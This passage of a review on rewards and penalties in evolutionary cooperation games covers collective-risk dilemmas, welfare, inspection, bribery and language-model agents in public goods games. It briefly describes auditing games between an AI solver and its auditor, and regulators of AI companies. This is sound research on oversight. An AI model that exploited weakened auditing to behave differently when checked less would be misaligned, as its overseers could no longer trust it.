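With a threshold of three out of ten, rewards did better than penalties at low risk, and penalties did slightly better only at very high risk. With a threshold of seven, penalties did slightly better than rewards. Chen and colleagues' switching rule again gave the best results, and Góis and colleagues prove that the switching point does not depend on the threshold or the risk. When the risk was low and the threshold high, neither rewards nor penalties were enough alone.

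They also found that, at low risk, switching from rewards to penalties too late did much less harm than switching too early, because an early switch leaves the population below the lower point with penalties spread too thinly to move it. At high risk, switching too early was slightly less harmful than switching too late. An institution that cannot count cooperators accurately should therefore keep rewarding for longer, unless it is confident that its members see the risk as high.

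The comparison holds the budget constant, so it does not measure the savings from stopping payments where cooperation spreads unaided. Góis and colleagues do not study incentives that depend on how far a group fell short of its threshold, leaving them for later work. Such incentives could save money, since a group one contributor short needs a smaller change than a group with no contributors.

### What an incentive costs when the gap varies

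The smallest sufficient incentive, θ₀, depends on the average payoff gap, which has a simple form in the collective-risk game. Averaged over every level of cooperation, the chance of being decisive in a large population is exactly 1/n, whatever the threshold. For a population of N players, the average gap is

cB − pB(N − n)/(n(N − 1)).

Duong and colleagues use groups of five drawn from a population of 20, with a threshold of two and a contribution of 0.1. At a risk of 0.9, the average gap is −0.042, meaning cooperators are better off on average, so θ₀ is zero for most targets. At β = 5, the long-run frequency of cooperation is 98% without any incentive.

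Like the 99% for rewards that stop too early, this figure leaves out the time spent in mixed states. With these values, the population tends towards a mixture with 11 or 12 cooperators and stays near it. After a mutant arrives, the population takes an average of about 1,200 rounds to become uniform again at β = 5, and about 250 trillion rounds at β = 50. Unless mutants arrive less often than that, an institution that relies on θ₀ will get 55% to 60% cooperation instead of 98%. This may be good enough, since 90% to 94% of groups reach the threshold in that mixture.

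Duong and colleagues treat the cost as mathematically intractable and compute it numerically. However, with the starting weights they use, the calculation simplifies. If W_i is e raised to β times the sum of (θ − d_k) over k = 1 to i, where d_k is the payoff gap with k cooperators and W_0 = 1, then the expected number of rounds with i cooperators is

N²/(i(N − i)) · (W_(i−1) + W_i)/(1 + W_(N−1)).

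Multiplying by iθ and summing over the states gives the reward bill. It agrees with the two limits they prove for rewards, N²θ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) when selection is very weak and N²θ when selection is very strong and θ exceeds every gap. The table shows the reward bill for one mutant in their example, with an efficiency of 1.

| Reward θ | Cost at β = 5 | Cost at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 226 | 4.4 million |
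| 0.10 | 210 | 180 |
| 0.15 | 199 | 68 |
| 0.20 | 196 | 81 |

A reward smaller than the contribution of 0.1 can be extremely expensive under strong selection. It moves the mixture towards more cooperation but cannot make full cooperation stable, so the institution keeps paying a population that never becomes uniform. Once the reward exceeds 0.1, cooperators earn more than defectors at every level of cooperation and quickly take over. Duong and colleagues find the same rise, fall and second rise in cost in their simulations. A higher risk makes this pattern more pronounced, probably because it makes the mixture more stable, so the institution pays a weak reward for longer.

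Penalties are far cheaper than rewards once the incentive is large enough. At β = 50 and θ = 0.15, they cost 3.7, compared with 68 for rewards, because nearly every contest begins and ends with a single defector. As before, these totals exclude the cost of rewarding a population in which everyone already cooperates.

### Small groups and local institutions

Santos and Pacheco find that cooperation does better in small groups, whether the threshold is fixed at two or set at half the group. Much of this is because a player's contribution is, on average, more likely to be decisive in a smaller group. At a risk of 0.9 and a contribution of 0.1, the average advantage of cooperating in a large population is +0.05 in groups of six and −0.01 in groups of ten.

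The share of cooperators can exaggerate how much better small groups do than large ones. With a threshold of two contributors, a contribution of 0.1 and certain loss if the group fails, cooperation in a large population settles at about 80% in groups of four and 7% in groups of 48. Yet 97% of the small groups and 88% of the large ones succeed, because even a large group needs only two contributors. Santos and Pacheco recommend several local agreements over a single global one, and they find that networks in which groups vary in size raise cooperation further. Well-connected cooperators earn a lot in large groups, where the threshold is easy to meet, and members of smaller groups copy them.

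Sanctions may also work better locally. In *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013), players can contribute, withhold, or contribute and pay for an institution that fines those who withhold. The institution can cover one group or the whole population, and operates only if enough players pay. Local institutions promoted widespread cooperation, especially when perceived risk was low, while a global institution brought only marginal improvements.

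A global institution must also reach a threshold of funders before it can operate. Suppose an institution needs a quarter of its members to fund it and 10% of players are willing to pay. In a population of 100, a global institution has 10 of the 25 payers it needs and never starts. If random groups of four each have their own institution, one payer per group is enough, and about 34% of groups have at least one. Those groups can then show others that sanctions work.

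*Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (2022) compared groups of nine volunteers with groups split into three subgroups of three. Both had to collect €180 or face a 90% risk of losing their remaining money. As the title indicates, the results favoured Ostrom's view that many small decision-making centres can manage a common resource. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) builds on the collective-risk dilemma to model institutions that emerge through elections rather than by appointment from outside.

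### How far the climate reading holds

The models describe many similar players who meet in random groups and copy those who earn more. The climate, by contrast, puts a small number of states in one group. If the group is the whole population, n equals N and the saving term in the average payoff gap disappears. Cooperators and defectors then face the same disaster, so defectors are always cB ahead and imitation favours them whatever the risk. This partly explains the advantage of small groups in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, where the largest groups contain 48 of the 50 players.

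But governments can choose policies by considering what would happen if they withdrew from an agreement, rather than by copying the richest neighbour. If exactly m states contribute, each is decisive and saves pB by staying in, so none gains by leaving as long as the risk p is greater than the contribution c. Santos and Pacheco write that rational players in a one-shot game will defect, because defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group. This compares different players' payoffs, whereas a rational player compares the payoffs of its own options. For strategic states, the harder problem is agreeing on which m of them will contribute.

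States also differ in wealth. If everyone has to contribute the same sum, richer players should be more willing, because they have more to lose. With a risk of 0.9 and a contribution of €5, the formula makes contributing worthwhile if the chance of being decisive is above 9% for a player with €60, or above 28% for a player with €20. Experiments have found the opposite. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), the six members of a group received between €20 and €60, and the poorer participants made the greater effort, sometimes twice that of the richer ones. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor. An institution that paid every contributor the same reward would not correct this imbalance, and one that spent its money where it changed behaviour most might have to pay the rich.

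The risk may change too. Most models keep it fixed, but *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (2024) lets it evolve along with behaviour in an unequal population, and *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) does the same for the cost of contributing. The table for groups of six suggests that changes in risk can affect an institution's budget. If success makes the danger seem remote and the perceived risk falls from 0.9 to 0.5, cooperation drops from 72% to 63%. If the perceived risk falls below 0.29, cooperation collapses and the institution has to pay to restart it.

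Góis and colleagues point out that sanctions between states are hard to impose. They are encouraged by their finding that rewards do more than sanctions to promote cooperation when the risk seems low and few states cooperate. But their model assumes the reward budget already exists, whereas states would have to raise it themselves.

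## Cooperation, cost and welfare as different targets

An institution can aim for as much cooperation as possible, or for a required level at the lowest cost to itself, as Duong and Han do. It can also aim for the highest social welfare, which is the population's total payoff minus what the institution spends. In the collective-risk game, for example, full cooperation would require permanent rewards but add little to the average payoff.

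*The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (2026) uses "welfare" in a different sense. In one scenario, agents choose the strategy whose followers have the largest total income. If 80 cooperators earn 1 each and 20 defectors earn 2 each, the totals are 80 and 40, so agents lean towards cooperating although each defector earns twice as much. This rule favours strategies that are already common. Below, welfare is a property of the whole population, and agents consider only their own payoffs.

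### Transfers and destroyed payoff

In the donation game, each cooperator adds b − c to the total payoff. A reward gives a cooperator θ and takes θ/a from the institution, where a is the efficiency of rewards. At an efficiency of 1, the reward is a pure transfer. At 0.7, the population loses 0.43 for every unit that reaches a cooperator. A penalty takes θ from a defector and θ/b̂ from the institution, where b̂ is the efficiency of penalties, and in these models nobody receives the fine. At an efficiency of 1, a fine of 2 takes 2 from the defector and 2 from the institution, a total loss of 4.

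If a share x of the population cooperates, welfare per person is

x(b − c) − xθ(1/a − 1) with rewards, and

x(b − c) − (1 − x)θ(1 + 1/b̂) with penalties.

The table applies these formulas to 50 players with b = 2, c = 1, β = 0.1 and very rare mutation. The last three columns give long-run welfare per person per round.

| Incentive θ | Long-run cooperation | Rewards, efficiency 1 | Rewards, efficiency 0.7 | Penalties, efficiency 1 |
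|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.04 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.54 |
| 1.32 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 1.00 | −0.29 | 1.00 |

Suppose the institution can only use rewards, with an efficiency of 0.7. If it wants the most cooperation, it should pay as much as it can. If it wants 50% cooperation at the lowest cost, it should pay 1.04. If it wants the highest welfare, it should pay 1.32, even though the population then defects a fifth of the time. A reward of 3 produces nearly complete cooperation, but everyone is worse off than if they had all defected.

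At an efficiency of 1, an institution that maximizes welfare has no reason to save money. A reward of 3 costs it 3 per person per round and a reward of 2 costs 1.98, but welfare is almost the same. Penalties reduce welfare most when they are too small, because many defectors then pay them and keep defecting. A fine of 2 produces nearly the same welfare as a costless transfer, and the institution spends only 0.018 per person per round.

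### The best incentive for welfare

Nguyen and colleagues rate penalties much lower in their 2026 analysis, because they count welfare over a different period. They start with a single mutant and add up welfare until everybody behaves alike again, as Duong and Han do with costs. If T_i is the expected number of rounds with i cooperators, the totals are

Σ T_i · i · [b − c − (1/a − 1)θ] for rewards, and

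Σ T_i · [i(b − c) − (N − i)(1 + 1/b̂)θ] for penalties.

In the public goods game, (r − 1)c replaces b − c.

Rewards with an efficiency above 1 raise welfare without limit, because the institution creates value by handing out money, whether or not anybody changes behaviour. For inefficient rewards, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best incentive is either zero or close to the payoff gap d. The distance from d shrinks in proportion to 1/β for rewards and (log β)/β for penalties. In their simulations, the best incentive is zero under weak selection and jumps to near d once β passes a critical value. For penalties, this happened only when the benefit was very large compared with the cost, as in their example with b = 5 and c = 0.2.

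The result makes sense under strong selection, where an incentive below d achieves nothing and one slightly above d is enough. A reward of d is worth paying only if the waste, d(1/a − 1), is smaller than the gain from cooperation, b − c. The efficiency a must therefore exceed d/(b − c + d), which is 0.51 for 50 players with b = 2 and c = 1. In the paper's theorems, the welfare curve changes shape at this same efficiency.

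The cheapest reward that secures a majority also lies near d when selection is strong, so the two aims require nearly the same reward. The paper's formula for the smallest sufficient incentive can hide this because it mistakenly omits dividing the payoff gap by a. With 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, a = 0.8 and β = 10, a 90% target requires spending 1.28 per cooperator, which is close to the welfare optimum. The printed formula gives 1.02, which would raise a cooperator's payoff by only 0.82. That is less than the gap, so almost everyone would defect.

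Nguyen and colleagues also compare a reward and a penalty that change payoffs by the same amount. Rewards give at least as much welfare at every incentive size if and only if

a ≥ b̂·h₁ / (h₀ + b̂(h₀ + h₁)),

where h₁ = H + 1, h₀ = H + 1/(N − 1) and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). For 50 players with equal efficiencies, the condition holds whenever the efficiency is above about 10%. A reward efficiency above 55% is enough to beat penalties of any efficiency. The abstract describes this as a comparison "for any given budget", but the budgets differ, because the institution pays cooperators in one case and fines defectors in the other.

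Both results depend on stopping the count when everyone behaves alike, which leaves out the rounds of full cooperation, when the population is richest and penalties waste nothing. With 50 players, strong selection, a reward efficiency of 1 and b − c = 1, a reward exactly equal to the gap gives a total of about 11,200, and a slightly larger one gives about 6,850. The larger reward has a lower total only because cooperators win sooner, which ends the count. In the long run, the population cooperates half the time under the smaller reward and nearly always under the larger one. The analysis is therefore reliable on the waste of inefficient rewards during a transition, but much less reliable on the choice between rewards and penalties for a permanent institution.

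### Welfare over the long run and on a grid

Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, average over all states, including full cooperation and full defection. They use the same game as the table above, with 50 players, β = 0.1 and a mutation rate of 0.001. When rewards have an efficiency of 1, welfare levels off as the reward grows, as it does in the table. With an efficiency of 0.7, welfare peaks at a reward of about 1.2, when roughly half the population cooperates. They report that penalties need an efficiency above 2 to give positive welfare. With an efficiency of 3, they find that welfare peaks at a fine of about 1.6 and 80% cooperation.

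The reported peak for fines is hard to reconcile with the model as described. With very rare mutation, raising a fine of efficiency 3 from 1.6 to 2 should raise welfare from 0.81 to 0.97, because fewer defectors remain to pay it. The mutation rate used in the study lowers both welfare values but should not reverse their order. Dong and colleagues did find that frequent mutation weakens the case for penalties.

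In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues asked the same question on a grid of 100 by 100 agents, where the institution can pay only cooperators who have a defecting neighbour. Among rewards that brought cooperation above 90%, a reward of about 2.6 had the lowest total cost and one of about 3.0 gave the highest welfare. The researchers rescaled both curves to run from 0 to 1, so the curves don't show how much welfare is lost by choosing the cheaper reward. The loss is probably small once most agents cooperate. A reward of efficiency 1 is a transfer, so only the payoffs from the game affect total welfare, and a cooperator and a defector together earn 1.8, compared with 2 for two cooperators.

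When the institution instead paid every cooperator until no defectors remained, the cheapest successful reward also gave the highest welfare if the efficiency was at most 1. At higher efficiency, spending more always raised welfare, so minimising cost conflicted with maximising welfare.

### Rewarding and fining the enforcers

Peer incentives also change the total payoff. A player who pays ε to give another player δ adds δ − ε, while one who pays ε to fine a defector δ removes δ + ε. Han and colleagues compared the two with ε = 1 and δ up to 5. Peer punishment usually produced more cooperation, while peer reward usually produced more welfare. Increasing δ tended to lower welfare under punishment and raise it under reward. At β = 1, neither kept cooperation above a very low level within this range.

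An institution can support peer punishers and peer rewarders or suppress them, for example if it regards the punishers as vigilantes and the rewarders as bribers. Nguyen and colleagues modelled this in 2026 with plain cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

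In a well-mixed population, a punisher earns less than a plain cooperator by ε times the share of defectors, and a rewarder earns less by ε times the share of non-defectors. With ε = 0.6 and 10% defectors, a subsidy of 0.06 offsets a punisher's cost, while a rewarder needs a subsidy of 0.54. Subsidising punishers is therefore cheap when defection is rare, which is also when second-order free-riders would otherwise replace them.

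In the simulations, 10,000 agents on a grid copied their neighbours for 100,000 steps, and the institution added 1 to or subtracted 1 from the payoffs of selected strategies. With ε = 0.6, no policy sustained cooperation when δ was 0.4 or 1. At δ = 3, cooperation was highest when the institution subsidised both rewarders and punishers, and lower when it also subsidised plain cooperators. For welfare, subsidising rewarders mattered more than subsidising punishers, and subsidising both brought almost no further gain over subsidising rewarders alone.

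Of the fines, only those on defectors helped, and they preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation at δ = 3. Fining both kinds of enforcer nearly eliminated cooperation, because it removed cooperators who were also restraining defectors.

The two halves of the experiment overlap because adding 1 to the payoffs of all three cooperative strategies changes every payoff difference exactly as subtracting 1 from defectors' payoffs does. Both policies should therefore produce the same cooperation and differ only in welfare. Subsidizing only enforcers did better than subsidizing all three strategies, so it should also do better than fining defectors.

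But these comparisons use only one incentive size. In this game the payoff gap is 2 minus the share of defectors, so a subsidy of 1 cannot close it unless everyone defects. Rewards for plain cooperators had little effect at this size but might well have worked if they had been larger, as they do in the models without enforcers. Defectors also survived under every policy, which is unsurprising with an incentive this small.

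### When raising the budget has a cost

Nguyen and colleagues state in their 2025 paper that an external budget funds the rewards and that the spending does not reduce the population's payoffs. Their welfare measure subtracts the spending but counts each unit raised as only one unit lost. Taxes usually cost society more than they raise, because collecting them takes money and people change their behavior to avoid them. A reward funded by taxes therefore has a net cost even at an efficiency of 1.

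If raising each unit of funds costs the population an extra λ, each unit of spending costs it 1 + λ. This has the same effect on welfare as lowering an efficiency from a to a/(1 + λ). The column for an efficiency of 0.7 in the first table therefore also describes perfectly efficient rewards when λ is about 0.43.

With both efficiencies at 1, a reward now wastes λθ per cooperator and a penalty wastes (2 + λ)θ per defector. Penalties give higher welfare when λx is greater than (2 + λ)(1 − x). For a cooperation level x above one half, this means

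λ > 2(1 − x)/(2x − 1).

| Cooperation level | Raising cost above which penalties are better |
|---|---|
| 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 2% |

The fundraising cost above which penalties are better than rewards does not depend on the size of the incentive or the selection intensity, as long as the reward and the penalty have the same effect on payoffs. An institution that wants to keep 99% of the population cooperating should prefer penalties if raising each 100 units costs just over 2 units extra. If mistakes are so common that only 75% cooperate, rewards are better unless raising each 100 units costs an extra 100.

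Monetary fines also waste less than these models assume. If the institution keeps the fine, it gains what the defector loses and has to raise less elsewhere. At an efficiency of 1, a fine of θ wastes only θ, whatever the value of λ, and the threshold falls to (1 − x)/x. At 90% cooperation that is 11% instead of 25%. Penalties such as exclusion or lost time bring in no revenue, so the table applies to them unchanged.

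## Monitoring, mistakes and bribery

The cost models assume that an institution always knows who defected, never fines a cooperator and employs officials who cannot be bribed. These assumptions matter more for penalties than for rewards. Once nearly everyone cooperates, an institution that punishes defectors spends almost nothing on penalties, so inspections, mistakes and keeping officials honest make up most of its costs.

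### Catching defectors

Suppose the institution catches a defector with probability q. A fine F then costs the defector qF on average, so an incentive of θ requires a fine of θ/q, or 10θ if the institution catches one defector in ten. Becker (1974) shows in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968) that if offenders care only about their average gain, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the number of offences unchanged, while society saves on police and courts. The cheapest policy would then be a very low chance of conviction and a very large fine.

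The saving can be large. In the earlier upkeep example, with a payoff gap of 1 and a penalty of 2, the fines cost 0.002 per agent per unit of time. If inspecting an agent costs 0.1, inspecting everyone adds 0.1 per agent, fifty times the cost of the fines. Inspecting one agent in ten and raising the penalty to 20 adds 0.01.

Rewards need less searching than penalties because cooperators have a reason to come forward with proof, while defectors have a reason to hide. Imperfect detection thus makes rewards cheaper relative to penalties. But rewards cost about 1.1 in the same example, so penalties remain cheaper unless inspecting everybody costs more than cooperation.

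The probability q depends on how much an inspector checks and how well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given fault is 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three audits. If the company gains from the fault every year until the auditor finds it, the fine has to be about 3.1 times the yearly gain, regardless of how many audits follow, because the gains accumulate along with the risk of discovery.

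The first limit of Becker's rule is that offenders may be unable to pay. In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a defector earns 2x when a share x of the population cooperates. If a fine can take at most what the defector earned in that round, and defectors are caught with probability q, the average loss is at most 2qx. This exceeds the gain of 1 from defecting only if x is above 1/(2q). Even with perfect detection, fines work only if more than half the population already cooperates, and with q = 0.8 the share must exceed 62.5%. Rewards are not limited by what the recipient earned, which is a reason to begin with them when offenders are poor.

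Friedman (1981) concludes that efficient punishments for many crimes should vary with the offender's income, although whether the rich should pay more or less is a complicated question. He also quotes Richard Posner's version of the rule, which sets the fine at the social cost of the offence divided by the probability of punishment. This fine can be much larger than deterrence requires. In the donation game, for example, a defector withholds 2 from the partner but gains only 1.

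A second limit is that people may not respond to the average punishment alone. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in US states, in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of punishment. In his theory, this implies that offenders like risk, and the best policy then combines a finite fine with a real chance of conviction.

Imitation can have the same effect even if nobody likes risk. Suppose agents follow the Fermi rule but compare payoffs from a single round instead of averages. Others readily copy a defector who escaped, and even a huge fine can only stop them from copying one who was caught. With d = 1, no fine sustains cooperation if q is below 5% at β = 0.1, 32% at β = 1 or 50% at β = 10.

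Thirdly, a large fine can reduce the chance of conviction. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high.

### Enforcing a rule that is too generous

In *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018), the probability of detection and the size of the fine again matter only through their product. Agents harvest a resource that regrows at rate r. Each cooperator takes a legal quota proportional to what remains. In the numerical examples, each defector takes 50% more, and the gain from cheating is a quarter of the remaining share of the resource. Inspectors catch defectors with probability q and fine them F, so cooperation spreads when qF is larger than that gain.

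The table gives the long-run outcomes that follow from their formulas.

| Growth rate r | Expected fine qF | Cooperators | Resource remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 84% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 61% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0% | 25% |

A faster-growing resource needs a larger expected fine, because there is more to steal. Full cooperation requires an expected fine, qF, of 0.042 at a growth rate of 0.6 and 0.125 at a growth rate of 1. In the first row, everyone obeys the rule and the resource still disappears, because the legal quotas add up to more than regrows, which better monitoring cannot fix. The equations leave out the cost of inspection, so they do not show which combination of q and F is cheapest.

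### Fining the innocent

Suppose the institution also fines a cooperator by mistake with probability w. Cooperators lose wF on average and defectors lose qF, so the fine improves the relative position of cooperators by only (q − w)F. To deliver an incentive of θ, the institution needs

F = θ/(q − w).

In the population of 50 with β = 0.1, a 90% cooperation target required an incentive of 1.49. If the institution catches 90% of defectors and wrongly fines 5% of cooperators, the fine must be 1.75 to reach the same target. If it fines cooperators as often as defectors, no fine helps.

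The same errors also weaken rewards. The institution denies some cooperators their reward and pays some defectors, so the difference in payoffs again shrinks by the factor q − w. But the effect on the institution's spending is very different. The table uses the upkeep example again, with d = 1, a mutation rate of 0.001 and an incentive of 1.1 to hold 99% cooperation.

| | No errors | q = 90%, w = 5% |
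|---|---|---|
| Size of each fine or reward | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| Upkeep cost with penalties | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Upkeep cost with rewards | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| Share of fines that hit cooperators | 0% | 85% |

Errors raise the cost of penalties sevenfold and the cost of rewards by only 12%, but penalties still cost the institution about a sixteenth as much as rewards. However, most of the people it fines have done nothing wrong, because cooperators outnumber defectors 99 to 1.

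Errors also reverse the earlier advice to punish heavily. When errors occur, raising the penalty from 1.1 to 2 increases the upkeep cost from 0.076 to 0.12, and the cost is lowest at a penalty of about 1.13.

The comparison is closer for social welfare. In the previous section, penalties gave higher welfare than rewards at 99% cooperation if raising each unit of funds cost more than 2% extra. With these errors, the extra cost must exceed 13%.

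If the institution saves on inspections as Becker proposed, by inspecting fewer agents and raising the fine, mistaken fines fall on fewer cooperators but are larger. An institution that inspects one agent in ten must fine 12.9 instead of 1.29. The average cooperator loses no more than before, but in each round one cooperator in 200 loses 12.9, in a game where full cooperation earns each player 1.

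*Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports an experiment with unreliable information in which giving one authority the sole right to punish stopped peers from punishing cooperators but did not increase cooperation.

### Officials who take bribes

A caught defector may offer the official a bribe. Both gain if the bribe is smaller than the fine and larger than what the official is paid for reporting the offence. If they agree on a bribe B, the defector loses B instead of the fine F, and the incentive shrinks in proportion. An official who can fine people without evidence can also demand money from cooperators. If cooperators and defectors pay the same, the incentive disappears, as it does when w equals q.

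Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2017, in which 274 people in Canada played in groups of four to seven. In each round, each player divided 10 points between themselves and a common pool, which returned 0.3 or 0.6 points to every member for each point contributed. A randomly chosen leader could use fixed taxes to punish players. Each tax point spent on punishment took 1 point from its target under a weak leader and 3 under a strong one. In the bribery version, players could also give points to the leader, who then chose for each player whether to accept the bribe, punish or do nothing.

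Contributions fell by 25% when bribery was possible. Strong leaders were better than weak ones at raising contributions when the pool's return was low and bribery was not possible. When leaders could be bribed, the odds of accepting a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders as for weak ones. Leaders had a clear incentive to accept, because they kept the whole bribe but received at most 0.6 points from each point contributed.

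The researchers then tried two forms of transparency. The table shows how much contributions changed, in standard deviations, compared with the basic bribery game.

| Leader and return from the pool | Bribery impossible | Players see leader's contribution | Players see everything the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, low return | +0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weak, high return | +0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
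| Strong, low return | +0.52 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| Strong, high return | +0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency recovered much of the loss, except where the leader was weak and the pool paid little. In those conditions, seeing only the leader's contribution made matters worse. Muthukrishna argues that transparency can confirm that bribery is normal, because it shows people what others do. Leaders who had grown up in more corrupt countries were somewhat more likely to take bribes. Each round had a new leader with no reputation to protect, which probably made bribery more attractive than it would be for a permanent official.

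Corruption may also rise and fall over time. In 2019, Lee, Iwasa, Dieckmann and Sigmund published an evolutionary model of bribery in which both officials and the people they oversee follow their own interests. According to IIASA (2019), a research institute in Austria, the model produces cycles, some lasting and some dying out, in which corruption rises as cooperation falls, then falls as cooperation recovers. Such a cycle could start like the drift away from peer punishment, because corrupt officials earn no less than honest ones when nobody offers bribes. An institution's efficiency would then vary over time, and a budget based on its honest periods would be too small.

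Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, are more optimistic. In their model, corrupt punishers defect without facing punishment. Small payments from cooperators to punishers destabilise corrupt societies and allow honest punishment to spread. The resulting societies are stable and better off.

The risk of bribery probably favours rewards over fines, because an official's power to extort depends on the size of the loss they can threaten. An official who hands out rewards of 1.1 can threaten to withhold 1.1, while one who catches one defector in ten and fines them 11 can threaten anyone with a loss of 11. Frequent inspections with modest fines would reduce that threat but give up the savings Becker's rule offers. The Canadian experiment had no leaders who gave rewards, so it does not test this comparison.

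### Whether people accept the authority

In 2011, Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman had farmers from Ugandan producer cooperatives play a public goods game in which one monitor could punish the other players. Farmers contributed more when they had elected the monitor than when a lottery had chosen the monitor. The game was artificial, but the players had experience of sharing work and income in their cooperatives.

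In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players transfer their power to punish to others. Cooperators who did not punish gave their power to people who would, so these groups sustained cooperation, while groups with ordinary peer punishment failed to. As in the Kiel vote described earlier, the players decided who would have power over them.

*Strike one hundred to educate one* reports earlier findings that punishment by peers works better than punishment by a central authority, unless the group elects the authority. Rewards worked equally well from either source. A distrusted institution therefore loses more by relying on penalties than on rewards. The models don't include trust, but if people who accept an authority feel some obligation to cooperate, the payoff gap shrinks. Each 0.1 reduction in the gap would save about 0.1 per agent per unit of time under rewards,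 and much less under penalties.

### Paying the inspectors

Becker's rule assumes that inspectors will inspect. Suppose each inspection takes effort worth 0.1 to the inspector, and the institution pays a bounty v for each violation found. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the share of violators times v exceeds 0.1. If violations become too rare to meet that condition, inspectors stop looking and defectors return, so the violation rate settles around 0.1/v, which is 10% with a bounty of 1 and 1% with a bounty of 10.

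The size of the fine does not appear in this calculation. A larger fine lets inspectors deter defectors with fewer inspections, so they inspect less often. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same effect in a game between an AI system that solves tasks and an auditor who checks it. Larger penalties for the solver lead to less auditing, and how often the solver behaves as intended depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

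Bounties also tempt inspectors to report violations that never happened. Small communities often let people who detect an offence keep part of the fine, but according to the review *Punishment*, this is likely to weaken central enforcement. The review cites an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues, in which punishment by leaders raised cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee instead of profiting from the punishment.

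A flat fee removes the temptation but gives inspectors no reason to work hard. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, propose a fee that the government takes back if the inspector misses a violation. They model a market of private regulators who check AI companies. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but earns 1 less than a low-quality one, which never catches any. Companies know which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to develop AI safely. The table shows what a regulator earns per company with a government payment of 1.2.

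| Behaviour of companies | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Fee with clawback: high quality | Fee with clawback: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good regulator deters violations and so collects nothing. Regulators then stop investing in quality, and companies become unsafe. Under the fee with clawback, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, a regulator earns more by investing in quality in the last row, the case that matters, as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of quality, here 1. A much larger payment would keep regulators strict even where society would prefer companies to take the risk. In the simulations, some regulators still became complacent when companies drifted towards always being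 safe (the first row).

The scheme needs a government that can discover what the regulators missed, so part of the monitoring cost shifts to the government. It also relies on companies noticing how good their regulator is. If they cannot tell, a careless regulator loses the fee only when a violation occurs. With 1% violators and an inspection cost of 0.1, the regulator must then stand to lose 10 for each missed violation to make inspecting worthwhile. An institution could lower that figure to about 2 by planting known violations in 5% of cases.

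Rewards need honest inspectors too, since defectors would otherwise claim them. If the institution pays 0.1 to have each agent inspected, the upkeep costs in the example with errors rise from 0.076 to 0.18 for penalties and from 1.22 to 1.32 for rewards. Penalties are still cheaper, but by a factor of about seven instead of sixteen.

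## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have recently put language models into the same games that people played in the earlier experiments. Each agent is a separate copy of a model. It receives the rules, its own history and some information about the others as text, and replies with a decision. In most of these experiments the agents sanction each other, but in one a central authority imposes the sanctions, and another has no sanctions.

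### Groups with and without sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. The other rules were the same as in the original, with 20 tokens to contribute, a multiplier of 1.6, and 20 more tokens for rewards and punishments in the sanctioning community. All agents could see the contributions, sanctions and earnings from the last five rounds. The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for.

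An agent earns 40 tokens a round if nobody contributes and 52 if everyone contributes everything. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
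| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

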